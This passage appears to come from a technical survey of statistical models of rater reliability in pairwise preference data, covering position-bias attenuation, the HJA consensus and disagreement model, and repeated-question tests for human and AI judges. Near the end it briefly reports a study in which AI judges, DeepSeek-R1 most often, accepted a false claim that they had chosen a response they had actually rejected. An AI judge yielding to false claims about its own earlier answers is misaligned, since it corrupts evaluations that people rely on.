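A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When most comparisons are close, its fitted coefficient is only about 1 − D² = 36% of the true one. A weaker bias lowers the coefficient much less, by about 4% if the judge picks the first response 60% of the time and 16% if it does so 70% of the time.

The factor applies near a tie and gets weaker as the gap in utility widens. This table shows the judge from the example, with a true β of 1:

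| Gap in utility | Picks the better response when it is first | When it is second | Average | β that the average suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 15% | 55% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 96% | 23% | 60% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 99% | 45% | 72% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 86% | 93% | 0.64 |

When the gap is large, the judge usually picks the better response in either position, so position matters less. A fit to a mixture of gaps gives a value in between, but Liu and colleagues prove that the fitted value is always below the true β when utilities are held fixed and both orders are equally common.

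### Showing both orders

Showing each pair in both orders is the standard remedy for position bias, and it protects the ranking. It doesn't restore β_k, because the calculation above already assumes that both orders are equally common. Swapping removes the part of the error proportional to b but leaves a part proportional to b², since 1 − D² is roughly 1 − b²/4 for small b. The remaining error is negligible for a weak bias and large for a strong one.

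The fit can underestimate β even more when the better response appears first less than half the time. Liu and colleagues give an example with β = 1 and b = 1 in which the better response appears first only 40% of the time, and the fitted coefficient is 0.528. If both orders were equally common, it would be about 0.8. If the better response appeared first 60% of the time, the fit would slightly overestimate β, at about 1.08.

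How one combines the two orders also matters. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same attenuation and shows that averaging log-odds avoids it. In the first row of the table, the log-odds are 2.70 when the better response is first and −1.70 when it is second, and their average is 0.5, the same as for an unbiased judge. Averaging the probabilities instead gives log-odds of only 0.18. However, a single choice has no finite log-odds, so with ordinary choice data one has to include b_k in the model and estimate it. *DIAL* also proves that when a judge has a position bias, the averaged probabilities generally don't follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, though such a model may still approximate them well.

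Qian and colleagues averaged probabilities in this way, so some of the differences between their judges' coefficients may reflect position bias.

### Evidence from AI judges

Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 judgments by AI models, from four datasets released with the judge-aware framework described earlier. In the framework's panel of eight judges, the more unequally a judge chose between the first and second positions, the lower its published coefficient, with almost no exceptions (rank correlation −0.98). The DeepSeek judge had the lowest coefficient, and on pairs it saw in both orders, it chose the first response more than 99% of the time.

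To test the factor 1 − D², they used 18 judges and 990 questions. They estimated the utilities and each judge's position effect on 594 questions. On another 198 they fitted each judge's β_k twice, once without the position effect and once with it. The ratio of the two fits should be close to 1 − D². These are five of the judges:

| Judge | D | β without position | β with position | Ratio | 1 − D² |
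|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.79 | 0.289 | 0.610 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.71 | 0.356 | 0.672 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.48 | 0.353 | 0.415 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.36 | 0.625 | 0.713 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 0.12 | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Llama-4-Scout is biased toward the second position, which lowers its rationality coefficient just as a bias toward the first would. Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios correlated at 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 3% higher than predicted (95% interval −2% to 8%).

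That correlation is somewhat inflated, because most of the spread comes from gemma and Llama-4-Scout. The predicted loss is below 25% for each of the other 13. The test also compares two fitted values, because nobody knows the true sensitivity of a real judge. Simulations partly solve this problem, since the true sensitivities of simulated judges are known. With 10,000 simulated judgments, including position effects reduced the typical error in the judges' sensitivities from 0.19 to 0.05, although the simulated judges followed OSCAR's own equation.

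The other three judges had such strong position biases that at least one of each judge's two fitted coefficients was zero, so their ratio was unusable. One of them was the DeepSeek judge, whose coefficient fell from 0.101 to 0 when the model included position. Its low published coefficient may therefore be partly an artefact, but nothing in the data suggests that it is good at judging quality. When a judge nearly always chooses by position, its answers contain very little information about its β_k.

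The improvement in prediction is easier to establish. Adding position effects to a model with judge coefficients lowered the log loss on held-out questions by 14% to 23%:

| Model | In-House | UltraFeedback | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β_k only | 0.6232 | 0.6089 | 0.5206 | 0.6147 |
| β_k and position | 0.4818 | 0.5045 | 0.4366 | 0.5286 |
| Position, length and model family, every β_k = 1 | 0.4877 | 0.5054 | 0.4499 | 0.5365 |
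| All of these (OSCAR) | 0.4813 | 0.4998 | 0.4363 | 0.5217 |

The model in the third row has no judge coefficients, yet it predicts far better than the model in the first. For these AI judges, knowing how each one reacts to position improves predictions much more than knowing its β_k.

Projects sometimes drop the judges with the lowest coefficients, and position effects change which judges those are. The three lowest judges changed on every dataset except Chatbot Arena, and on MT-Bench only one of the original three remained. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges, and its sensitivity, on a scale comparable across the two fits, rose from 0.014 to 0.604.

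The ranking of the models under evaluation changed less. On MT-Bench, the model without position effects ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Including position effects swapped these two, the only change among the six models, and the new order matched a ranking fitted to 1,689 human votes on the same responses. The adjusted utilities also predicted the human votes slightly better, with a log loss of 0.5604 against 0.5687.

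All of this evidence comes from AI judges. The algebra applies to people too, but the loss depends on D², so the loss will be small unless their position bias is strong. Bugakova and colleagues' experiments with workers suggest that people have some position bias, but did not measure D.

### Tastes as omitted terms

The derivation of 1 − D² applies to position bias and to any other taste or bias that is equally likely to favor the better or the worse response, whatever the gap between them. Suppose a rater likes brevity, and the briefer response is the better one half the time at every gap. The averaged curve is then the same as before, with the strength of this taste in place of b. If the rater picks the briefer of two otherwise equal responses 90% of the time, their apparent coefficient near a tie would also be only 36% of the true one.

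This is a general property of logistic models. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), which concerns a related model of choices in social networks, explains that leaving out a predictor shrinks the remaining coefficients even if the predictor is uncorrelated with the others. This doesn't happen in linear regression. It happens in a logistic model because the amount of random noise is fixed, so the model can only represent the added apparent randomness by shrinking the remaining coefficients.

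The decided rater is a clean example. This rater's offsets add 5 to the log-odds of A over B, subtract 5 from those of B over C, and leave A against C unchanged. Multiplying each number by the gap in shared utility and adding up gives 5 − 5 + 0 = 0, so the taste is uncorrelated with the shared utilities. It pulls toward the shared order on one pair and equally hard against it on another. The drop from a β of 1 to 0.56 is therefore entirely attenuation. Yu and colleagues define a judge's sensitivity in a way that avoids this. If the consensus is 1, 0 and −1, their formula gives the decided rater

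(6 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 4 × (−1)) / (1² + 0² + (−1)²) = 1.

However, tastes differ from position in an important way. An experimenter can make position independent of quality by showing both orders, but nothing makes a rater's tastes independent of the shared utilities. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem that covers any small omitted term. With the shared utilities held fixed, it reduces to

change in β_k ≈ Σwdt / Σwd²,

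where t is what the taste adds to the log-odds of the better option and w is a positive weight that is largest for close comparisons. If a rater's tastes mostly oppose the shared order, the sum in the numerator is negative and β_k falls further. If they reinforce it, β_k can rise.

For instance, suppose a rater with β = 1 agrees with everyone about A and B but dislikes C by three more units than others do. Fitting only a coefficient gives this rater a β of about 1.9. The rater looks unusually careful because their unusual taste agrees with the ranking. Unmodelled tastes can therefore distort β_k in either direction, whereas position bias with equal orders and fixed utilities can only lower it.

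This can penalise the rater who knows most. Yu and colleagues describe three judges of three answers to a coding question: A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a subtle fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert ranks A first, while two general-purpose judges prefer B, so the consensus ranking is B, A, C. All three judges have a sensitivity of 1. If we hold the utilities at the consensus values and fit only a coefficient for each judge, the expert gets 0.82 and the others get 0.94. A project that weighted judges by these coefficients would give the expert the least weight on this question, even though the expert is right.

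In practice, the utilities are estimated together with the coefficients, so unmodelled tastes distort the ranking too. Yu and colleagues simulated nine judges, six reliable on mathematics and three on coding, who answered almost at random outside their own field. None of the models was given the field of each question. A pooled Bradley–Terry model recovered the correct ranking in none of 50 runs, a model with only judge coefficients in 35, and Yu and colleagues' model, which also represents systematic disagreement, in 48. Adding a coefficient for each judge can therefore improve the ranking greatly, even when it is the wrong kind of parameter for the way the judges differ.

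Tastes are also harder to correct for than position bias. Swapping two responses changes only their positions, but no such swap changes a response's style without affecting its quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that removing a content-dependent bias using comparisons alone amounts to an assumption built into the prior. Even the direction of position bias varied among the fifteen AI judges it examines, so a single correction would not work for the whole panel.

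### Two readings of a low coefficient

Some current methods treat a rater who departs from the others as unreliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has one true preference and estimates it from several annotators' answers. It also estimates a table for each annotator of how often that person gives each answer (first, second or tie) when each answer is the true one. The annotator's reliability score is their average probability of giving the correct answer.

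They then train the language model on the inferred preferences, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. They say the true preference is a statistical summary and need not be the only correct answer, but the scores still count dissent as error. If the shared order counts as the truth and ties are ignored, the careless rater and the decided rater would again get the same score, about 0.63. The table for a rater who always picks the first answer would show the habit, but averaging the table's correct entries hides it.

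*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats a low β as a sign that the robot's model is missing something the person cares about, rather than as evidence of low rationality. In one example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but the robot's model of what people want doesn't include distance from the table. No objective the robot can represent explains the pushes, so the estimated β is low for every objective, and the robot relies less on what it has inferred from the pushes.

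I think this is the better default for a rater whose answers are consistent, because it leads the modeller to look for the missing term. It isn't safe for every rater, since careless answers also produce a low β. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may also make the opposite mistake, explaining a person's input fairly well with the wrong objective and treating the rest as slight noise. This becomes more likely as the set of possible objectives grows, and they expect that only much more input from the person would reveal the error.

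## Models that give each rater both kinds of parameter

A rationality coefficient is hard to interpret if it reflects a rater's tastes as well as their noise, so it is natural to fit each rater's utility parameters at the same time. Researchers have mostly developed the two kinds of parameter separately. In their statistical review of RLHF, Liu and colleagues treat rationality coefficients and personalised rewards as different lines of work, and note that a coefficient reduces all the differences between raters to one number that stays the same in every context.

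Evidence from AI judges suggests that a single parameter per rater is not enough. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges were 86% consistent with themselves over repeated trials but agreed with each other only 76% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety judgments, with especially weak agreement about cultural sensitivity. Noise that affected every judge equally would lower both self-consistency and agreement between judges, so the gap probably reflects lasting differences between judges.

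### Consensus, sensitivity and disagreement

The most developed model with both kinds of parameter is the Heterogeneous Judge-Aware model (HJA) of Yu and colleagues, parts of which have come up already. Put all the scores in a table S, with a row for each of K judges and a column for each of N options. The difference between two entries in a row is that judge's log-odds for the two options. HJA writes the table as

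S = γμᵀ + UVᵀ,

which for judge k and option i means

S_ki = γ_k μ_i + U_k1 V_i1 + … + U_kr V_ir.

- μ_i is the consensus score of option i.
- γ_k is judge k's sensitivity to the consensus. It tells us how much the judge's scores rise for each unit of consensus score.
- V_i1 is option i's place on the first dimension of disagreement, which might be terseness, and U_k1 is how strongly judge k favors options that are high on it.
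- r is the number of such dimensions.

The sensitivity γ_k resembles a rationality coefficient but multiplies only the consensus. In the general equation for a rater, β_k multiplies the rater's personal offsets as well as the shared utilities. When r = 0, HJA has no disagreement term and becomes the model in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, in which judges differ only in β_k.

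Describing disagreement with a few dimensions takes far fewer parameters than giving each judge a separate score for every option. For ten judges and twenty options, HJA with one dimension of disagreement takes 54 parameters, while separate scores take 190, after removing the constants that cancel.

### What each constraint rules out

Even if S were known perfectly, many values of γ, μ, U and V would be possible, for the same reason that β_k cannot be determined when the scores are free. Yu and colleagues use four groups of constraints to select one set of values.

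Centering requires the consensus scores and each column of V to sum to zero over the options. This rules out adding a constant to all of a judge's scores, which would not affect any comparison.

The scaling constraints concern the judges. The sensitivities must average 1, so we cannot double μ and halve every γ_k. Each column of U must also sum to zero over the judges, which stops us from taking a taste that all the judges share out of the consensus and calling it disagreement. If we average S over the judges, the sensitivities average to 1 and the disagreement averages to zero, leaving

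μ_i = (1/K) Σ_k S_ki.

The consensus is therefore just the average of the judges' scores, after centering.

Orthogonality requires every column of V to be uncorrelated with the consensus, so that Σ_i μ_i V_i1 = 0 and likewise for the other dimensions. This rule determines how each rater's scores divide between sensitivity and disagreement. After centering, the decided rater's scores of 6, 0 and 4 become 2.67, −3.33 and 0.67. If the consensus is 1, 0 and −1, these scores equal a sensitivity of 1 plus disagreement of 1.67, −3.33 and 1.67, but they also equal a sensitivity of 2 plus disagreement of 0.67, −3.33 and 2.67. Only the first satisfies the rule, because the disagreement in the second still contains a multiple of the consensus.

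If we multiply a judge's scores by the consensus scores and add up, orthogonality removes the disagreement and gives

γ_k = Σ_i S_ki μ_i / Σ_i μ_i².

This is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts the judge's scores from the consensus.

The last group, which Yu and colleagues call subspace anchoring, matters most when there are several dimensions. It requires the columns of V to be uncorrelated, with a mean square of 1, and the columns of U to be orthogonal and ordered from largest to smallest. We can then no longer mix two dimensions into two new ones, or double U and halve V. We can only reverse the sign of a dimension in both U and V, which doesn't change anyone's scores. The theory assumes that no two dimensions are equally strong, because we could still mix dimensions that were.

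### The running example as a panel

The consensus is the panel's average, so we add two raters to the running example to make the scores average 1, 0 and −1. The third rater likes long-winded answers as much as the decided rater dislikes them, and the fourth has ordinary tastes and little noise.

| Rater | Centered scores for A, B, C | Sensitivity γ_k | Disagreement on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
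| Careless rater | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Decided rater | 2.67, −3.33, 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.67, −3.33, 1.67 |
| Third rater | −0.67, 3.33, −2.67 | 1.0 | −1.67, 3.33, −1.67 |
| Fourth rater | 1.6, 0, −1.6 | 1.6 | 0, 0, 0 |

The careless rater and the decided rater agreed with the shared order at the same rate, and a model where only β_k varies gave them similar coefficients (0.4 and 0.56). HJA clearly distinguishes them, giving the careless rater low sensitivity and no disagreement, and the decided rater average sensitivity and a lot of disagreement, most of it about B.

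These sensitivities depend on which other raters are in the panel. With only the careless and decided raters, the same scores give sensitivities of 0.11 and 1.89, because the average is then much closer to the decided rater's scores.

### Fitting the model

With real data nobody knows S, so Yu and colleagues estimate all the parts together by maximum likelihood. Their algorithm starts from a pooled Bradley–Terry fit for μ and sets every γ_k to 1. It also fits each judge separately and compresses what remains into r dimensions, using a singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table with a few patterns. It then repeats three steps:

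1. Hold μ and V fixed, and estimate γ and U.
2. Hold γ and U fixed, and estimate μ and V.
3. Move any part of V that is correlated with μ into the sensitivities, then recompute the dimensions so that all the constraints hold again.

Each of the first two steps is a logistic regression with a penalty on moving far from the previous round's values. The third step, called re-anchoring, changes the parameters but not the scores, so all predictions stay the same. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but it can have several peaks. The proof that the algorithm finds the right peak assumes that it starts close enough to that peak.

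### The coding expert

Yu and colleagues illustrate the model with the coding expert and two general-purpose judges described earlier. These are the numbers behind the example, in which every judge has a sensitivity of 1:

| | A (correct, terse) | B (polished, fatal bug) | C (incomplete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's disagreement | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expert's scores | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
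| Each generalist's disagreement | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each generalist's scores | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, and each generalist 15% of the time. A wins 30.6% of the pooled comparisons, so a pooled model ranks B, the buggy answer, first. Giving each judge a separate sensitivity would not help, because if all the sensitivities are positive, the model must rank A and B in the same order for every judge.

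HJA can represent the reversal, but its consensus also ranks B first. It cannot identify the dissenting judge as the one who understands code. It does add a separate ranking for that judge, with A at the top, which a project team can use if it has some other reason to trust the expert on coding questions.

### Sensitivity is not consistency

It would be natural to read γ_k as a cleaned-up measure of care, with tastes safely removed. A new rater shows why this is wrong. Keep the consensus at 1, 0 and −1, and suppose the rater has scores of 5 for A, −10 for B and 5 for C. This person prefers A to B and C to B with a probability above 99.9999%, and is indifferent between A and C. The sensitivity is

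(5 × 1 + (−10) × 0 + 5 × (−1)) / 2 = 0,

the same as for someone who flips a coin every time.

To compare sensitivity with consistency more generally, we can calculate how often a rater would give the same answer if asked the same question twice. For a pair on which the rater picks the first option with probability p, this is p² + (1 − p)². The table averages it over the three pairs:

| Rater | Scores for A, B, C | Same answer twice | Sensitivity |
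|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Careless rater | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 54% | 0.4 |
| Ordinary tastes, β = 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 67% | 1 |
| Rater with strong feelings about B | 5, −10, 5 | 83% | 0 |
| Extra dislike of C, β = 1 | 1, 0, −4 | 85% | 2.5 |
| Decided rater | 6, 0, 4 | 92% | 1 |

Sensitivity and consistency rise together among raters with ordinary tastes, but this relationship does not hold once tastes differ. For example, the most consistent rater in the table has the same sensitivity as someone who answers differently a third of the time.

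The algebra shows where the tastes go. If the shared utilities equal the consensus, then S_ki = β_k(μ_i + δ_ki), and the formula for sensitivity becomes

γ_k = β_k [1 + Σ_i μ_i δ_ki / Σ_i μ_i²].

So γ_k equals β_k only when the rater's offsets are uncorrelated with the consensus. The rater who dislikes C by three more units than other people has β = 1, but the extra dislike agrees with the panel's ranking, so the bracket is 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. A taste that opposes the ranking lowers γ_k and can make it zero or negative. We also can't use the formula to recover β_k from γ_k without knowing the offsets.

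Yu and colleagues say much the same about their own parameter. They define γ_k as sensitivity to the consensus ranking, as opposed to a judge's overall quality, and explain that a judge who is weakly aligned with the consensus can still have strong, structured preferences. They also give another form of the model, in which the coefficient multiplies the disagreement as well:

S_ki = γ_k (μ_i + Ũ_k1 V_i1 + … + Ũ_kr V_ir).

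They describe γ_k in this form as a global sensitivity, which sounds closer to a rationality coefficient. But if V remains uncorrelated with μ, the formula for γ_k is unchanged, so every rater gets the same value as before. Only the units of disagreement change, since Ũ_k1 is U_k1/γ_k. This form also can't describe the rater with scores of 5, −10 and 5, because a γ_k of zero would make all their scores zero.

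Choice modellers also have to decide whether scale multiplies only the average tastes, as in HJA's main form, or each person's deviations from them too. In the generalized multinomial logit model, one parameter controls this. *Robustly estimating the marginal likelihood for cognitive models via importance sampling* (2019) applies that model to people's choices about whether to take a test.

### What the orthogonality convention buys

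Although orthogonality is a convention, it is a useful one. It leaves the smallest possible disagreement, in the sense that no other multiple of the consensus comes closer to the judge's scores. It also makes the squares add up:

Σ_i S_ki² = γ_k² Σ_i μ_i² + Σ_i (disagreement on i)².

For the decided rater this is 18.7 = 2 + 16.7, so disagreement accounts for 89% of the total. It accounts for none of the careless rater's total. Yu and colleagues call the square root of the last term residual leverage, and recommend checking it alongside γ_k before deciding that a judge is reliable.

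Each part also has a single value, apart from the signs of the dimensions, so a confidence interval for it is meaningful. Yu and colleagues derive intervals for the gap between two options in consensus score, the gap between them in one judge's scores, and each γ_k. They prove that these intervals become accurate as a fixed panel makes more comparisons. This helps when trustworthy judges are scarce, because the panel does not have to grow.

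### Tests on simulated panels

The main simulations had four judges, eight options and one dimension of disagreement, with 400 to 3,000 comparisons and 50 runs per setting. With more data, HJA recovered the scores and the consensus ranking more accurately, and its intervals became better calibrated. The pooled model and the model with only β_k converged to incorrect scores, and their accuracy fell further below HJA's as disagreement increased. A fourth method fitted each judge separately and then searched for common dimensions. Its estimates were noisier than HJA's because it shared no information between judges until the second step.

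The simulated answers followed HJA's own equation, so these results mainly show that the fitting procedure works. Leaving out the re-anchoring step made the estimated scores worse, though it preserved much of the ranking.

In the simulation with hidden fields of expertise, HJA found the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs. This is a harder test because the data did not follow HJA's equation, but the result depends on what counts as correct. Option A was better at coding, which made up 65% of the tasks, and option B was better at mathematics. Averaged over tasks, each of the six mathematics judges favored B by 3.36 units, and each of the three coding judges favored A by 10.14. The average over all nine judges favors A by 1.14, so Yu and colleagues counted A as correct. HJA also defines its consensus as an average of scores, whereas a majority vote of the judges would have chosen B.

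Predictive accuracy doesn't depend on that choice. HJA correctly predicted 71% of held-out comparisons from this simulation, compared with 55% for the pooled model and 54% for the model with only β_k.

### Tests on four panels of AI judges

Yu and colleagues then used the four datasets released with the judge-aware framework, which contain between 9,706 and 35,839 usable comparisons each. The options are AI models and all the judges are AI models too. A first test predicted held-out judgments. A second did the same for the pairs whose pooled win rates were closest to 50%, at most seven pairs per dataset. A third added ten noisy judges and measured how well the ranking matched the one from the original data, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The results are averages over 20 random seeds:

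| Test | Dataset | HJA | β_k only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Chatbot Arena | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| | MT-Bench | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| | UltraFeedback | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| | In-House | 62% | 61% | 61% |
| Accuracy on closest pairs | Chatbot Arena | 68% | 58% | 57% |
| | MT-Bench | 74% | 62% | 62% |
| | UltraFeedback | 69% | 55% | 55% |
| | In-House | 60% | 58% | 57% |
| Match after ten noisy judges | Chatbot Arena | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
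| | MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| | UltraFeedback | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| | In-House | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The two simpler models have almost identical accuracy because positive coefficients give every judge the same predicted winner, as in the coding example. HJA can predict different winners for different judges, and on three datasets this raised held-out accuracy by six to eight percentage points.

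The gain was larger on the closest pairs. When the judges' answers are evenly split, a model can predict individual answers only if the judges firmly disagree. HJA's accuracy of 68% to 74% on the three public datasets therefore suggests that many apparent ties were firm disagreements.

HJA did little better than the simpler models on the In-House data. That dataset has 45 options and averages only 2.3 comparisons for each combination of judge and pair it covers, against 32 in MT-Bench. But sparse data can't be the whole explanation, because HJA gained eight points on UltraFeedback, which averages only 4.1. The noisy-judge results need some caution, because the team tuned the algorithm's step penalty specially for part of that test on UltraFeedback, and did the same for the closest pairs in the In-House data.

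Finally, they added one heavily biased source that always favored the bottom third of the options and supplied about as many comparisons as the whole original panel. The rank correlation between HJA's new and original rankings was 0.62 on UltraFeedback, but 0.23 on MT-Bench, 0.17 on Chatbot Arena and −0.33 on the In-House data. The other models did worse on the three public datasets and about as badly on the In-House data, with correlations between −0.33 and 0.06. HJA's consensus is an average, so a large enough biased source can still control it. Yu and colleagues warn against using the model to certify rankings when judges may be adversarial.

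#### A judge with high sensitivity and high leverage

On Chatbot Arena, the judge GLM-4.5-Air had unusually high sensitivity to the consensus and unusually high residual leverage. Selecting judges by γ_k alone would have ranked it near the top. Yu and colleagues instead interpret it as a judge with strong idiosyncratic preferences, which also affected the estimates for other judges. On MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, Llama-4-Scout looked like pure noise while GLM-4.5-Air was on the panel, but had moderate sensitivity after the team removed GLM-4.5-Air.

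Position bias could also explain some of these estimates. HJA does not model presentation effects, and Liu and colleagues found strong position effects in several of these judges, including Llama-4-Scout on the In-House data. If such a judge gets each pair equally often in both orders, the attenuation described earlier shrinks all of its scores, so the estimates of γ_k and the disagreement are both too small. If one option appears mostly in the position the judge favors, the effect can look like a preference for that option.

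In the In-House data, the disagreement terms showed similar preferences among judges from the Qwen family, and also between the closely related Kimi and Moonshot judges. On Chatbot Arena, after removing GLM-4.5-Air, the team saw no sign that judges favored models from their own family. The team treats such patterns as hypotheses to check.

### What the model needs

To estimate a judge's scores, HJA needs enough comparisons, and they must connect all the options. Suppose a judge compares options 1, 2 and 3 with each other, and 4, 5 and 6 with each other, but never compares across the groups. Raising the first three scores by the same amount, however large, would not change the probability of the judge's choices. Other judges' comparisons can sometimes supply the missing information through the shared dimensions, but the conditions for this are hard to verify, and Yu and colleagues advise avoiding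 such data unless samples are very limited.

A leaderboard can meet this requirement because each judge compares the same few models repeatedly, but the usual RLHF dataset does not, since most responses appear in only one comparison and no rater's answers link those responses to one another.

The analyst must also choose r, which can be at most the smaller of K − 1 and N − 2. Cross-validation tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts answers left out of the fit. In simulations with 3,000 comparisons, it chose r = 0 in all 50 runs when judges differed only in sensitivity, and in 48 of 50 when 10% of the answers were reversed at random. It never chose zero when there was a real dimension of disagreement. Random errors seldom made it find a difference in taste that didn't exist, at least with this much data. A choice of r = 0 means that the data don't support a reproducible pattern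 of disagreement, but small differences in taste may still exist.

The confidence intervals also require answers to be independent given the judges' scores. That is doubtful when many judgments concern the same prompt, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with about 120 of the comparisons used here. Liu and colleagues simulated this kind of dependence for OSCAR. Nominal 95% intervals calculated without accounting for it contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time. Treating all the judgments of a prompt as one cluster restored coverage to about 95%.

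### Disagreement over known features

A model can use features that the modeller has measured instead of discovering dimensions of disagreement. This lets it share information between options that nobody has compared directly. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) combines matrix factorisation, which finds shared taste dimensions, with Gaussian processes, which assume that options with similar features have similar values. The model jointly estimates a crowd's consensus and its members' personal preferences.

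OSCAR also belongs to this group. Its features are position, length and model family, and each judge's reactions to them add to the log-odds separately from the judge's sensitivity to quality, as the disagreement does in HJA. Because the modeller specifies the features in advance, OSCAR doesn't need an orthogonality rule to separate them from quality, but it needs data in which the features and quality vary separately.

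Liu and colleagues give an example in which judges' choices can't separate the quality of the responses from the judges' bias toward or against their own model families. Two judges from different families compare one response from each family, and both choose each response half the time. The responses may be equally good and the judges impartial. Or the first response may be better by one unit, while the first judge is biased against its own family by one unit and the second is biased toward its own by the same amount. Both descriptions predict 50% for each judge in either display order, so more answers from these two judges would not show which is correct. A judge from a third family would help because neither response comes from its own family, so its choices depend only on the responses' quality once the model has accounted for position and length.

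## Which data separate a careless rater from one with different tastes

In most preference datasets, each rater judges many unrelated pairs once each, which reveals little about why raters disagree. Researchers who choose their own questions can learn more, most simply by asking each rater some questions twice.

### Repeated questions

A rater who picks the first option of a pair with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², provided that the two answers are independent. The figure approaches 100% for anyone with a firm preference, whether or not other people share it. Here it is for each pair in the running example:

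| | A and B | B and C | A and C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rater | 52% | 52% | 57% | 54% |
| Decided rater | 99.5% | 96% | 79% | 92% |

The careless rater and the rater with different tastes both agree with the shared order 63% of the time, but the one with different tastes is far more consistent when shown the same pair again. About twenty repeated pairs from each rater would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level. Both raters need to repeat the same pairs, because anyone is less consistent on close calls.

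Real people fall between these two. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response again in 68% of repeats. If every pair had the same p, that would make p about 80%. The true p is probably a little higher, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. With only 75 repeats, the 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from about 57% to 77%, without accounting for all the repeats coming from ten people. Because of the inconsistency, the team tested its reward model only on pairs where the participant had called one response much better.

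Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose repeated questions as a way to monitor human annotators. In their model, a rater pays attention to a share q of the questions and flips a coin on the rest. Even an attentive rater sometimes fails to reproduce an earlier preference and guesses instead, with probability e. The chance of the same answer twice is then

½ + q(1 − e)/2.

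Repeating questions therefore measures only the product q(1 − e). If the agreement rate is 68%, the product is 0.36. The rater could be paying attention to 36% of the questions with perfectly stable preferences, or to all of them with very unstable preferences. The paper assumes that e is small and does not measure it.

The usual alternative to repetition is to have an expert check a sample of each rater's answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 answers to assess one rater reliably, because most pairs are close calls. Repetition needs fewer answers in their calculations, and it doesn't penalise a rater for disagreeing with the expert.

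That advantage depends on why the pairs are close. If an attentive rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, setting the two formulas equal with q = 1 gives e = 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50%. So if each person is torn between the two options, attentive raters repeat their choices no more often than coin-flippers do. A pair that splits the population evenly is therefore useful for this test only if the split comes from people with firm, opposite preferences.

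When a comparison is repeated, a rater who remembers the first answer may give it again to be consistent, while one whose tastes have changed will look noisy. A longer delay between repeats reduces the first problem but worsens the second. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which collected human ratings of how similar two responses were, repeated pairs after a substantial delay and with the responses in reverse order.

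Repeated questions to an AI judge need separate conversations, because the judge can read its earlier answer in the same one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, told fifteen AI judges that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when the conversation contained only its original choice and not its reasoning. A judge whose sampling settings make it always output its most probable answer will also repeat itself almost perfectly, even if it gave that answer a probability of only 51%.

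Finally, consistency may be related to taste. On PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the human annotators rated content an average of 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. The scale may explain part of this difference, since ratings near 100 have little room to vary. Dropping inconsistent annotators from this dataset would still remove many of the more permissive ones.

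### Swapped order

Repeating a question in the same order makes a rater with a position bias look reliable. Take a rater with b_k = 2.2 who ignores the content of the responses, and so picks the first one 90% of the time. If the order stays the same, this rater gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If the order changes, the rater chooses the same response twice with probability

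0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

Noise and taste alone can't produce an agreement rate below 50%, because p² + (1 − p)² is never less than one half. A rate well below 50% is therefore clear evidence of a presentation effect. Higher rates are harder to interpret, because noise and a mild position bias both lower them. Separating the two requires some repeats in the same order and some in the opposite order.

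In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two AI judges compared pairs of research ideas in both orders. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its decision in at least 89.0% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%. These figures rule out a strong position bias on most pairs, but they don't show how many of the decisions that changed would have changed even if the order had stayed the same.

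### Cycles and clustered disagreements

Three responses to the same prompt allow a test that needs no repeats, because no fixed ranking can produce a cycle. If a rater answers each of the three pairs once, the chance of a cycle in either direction is

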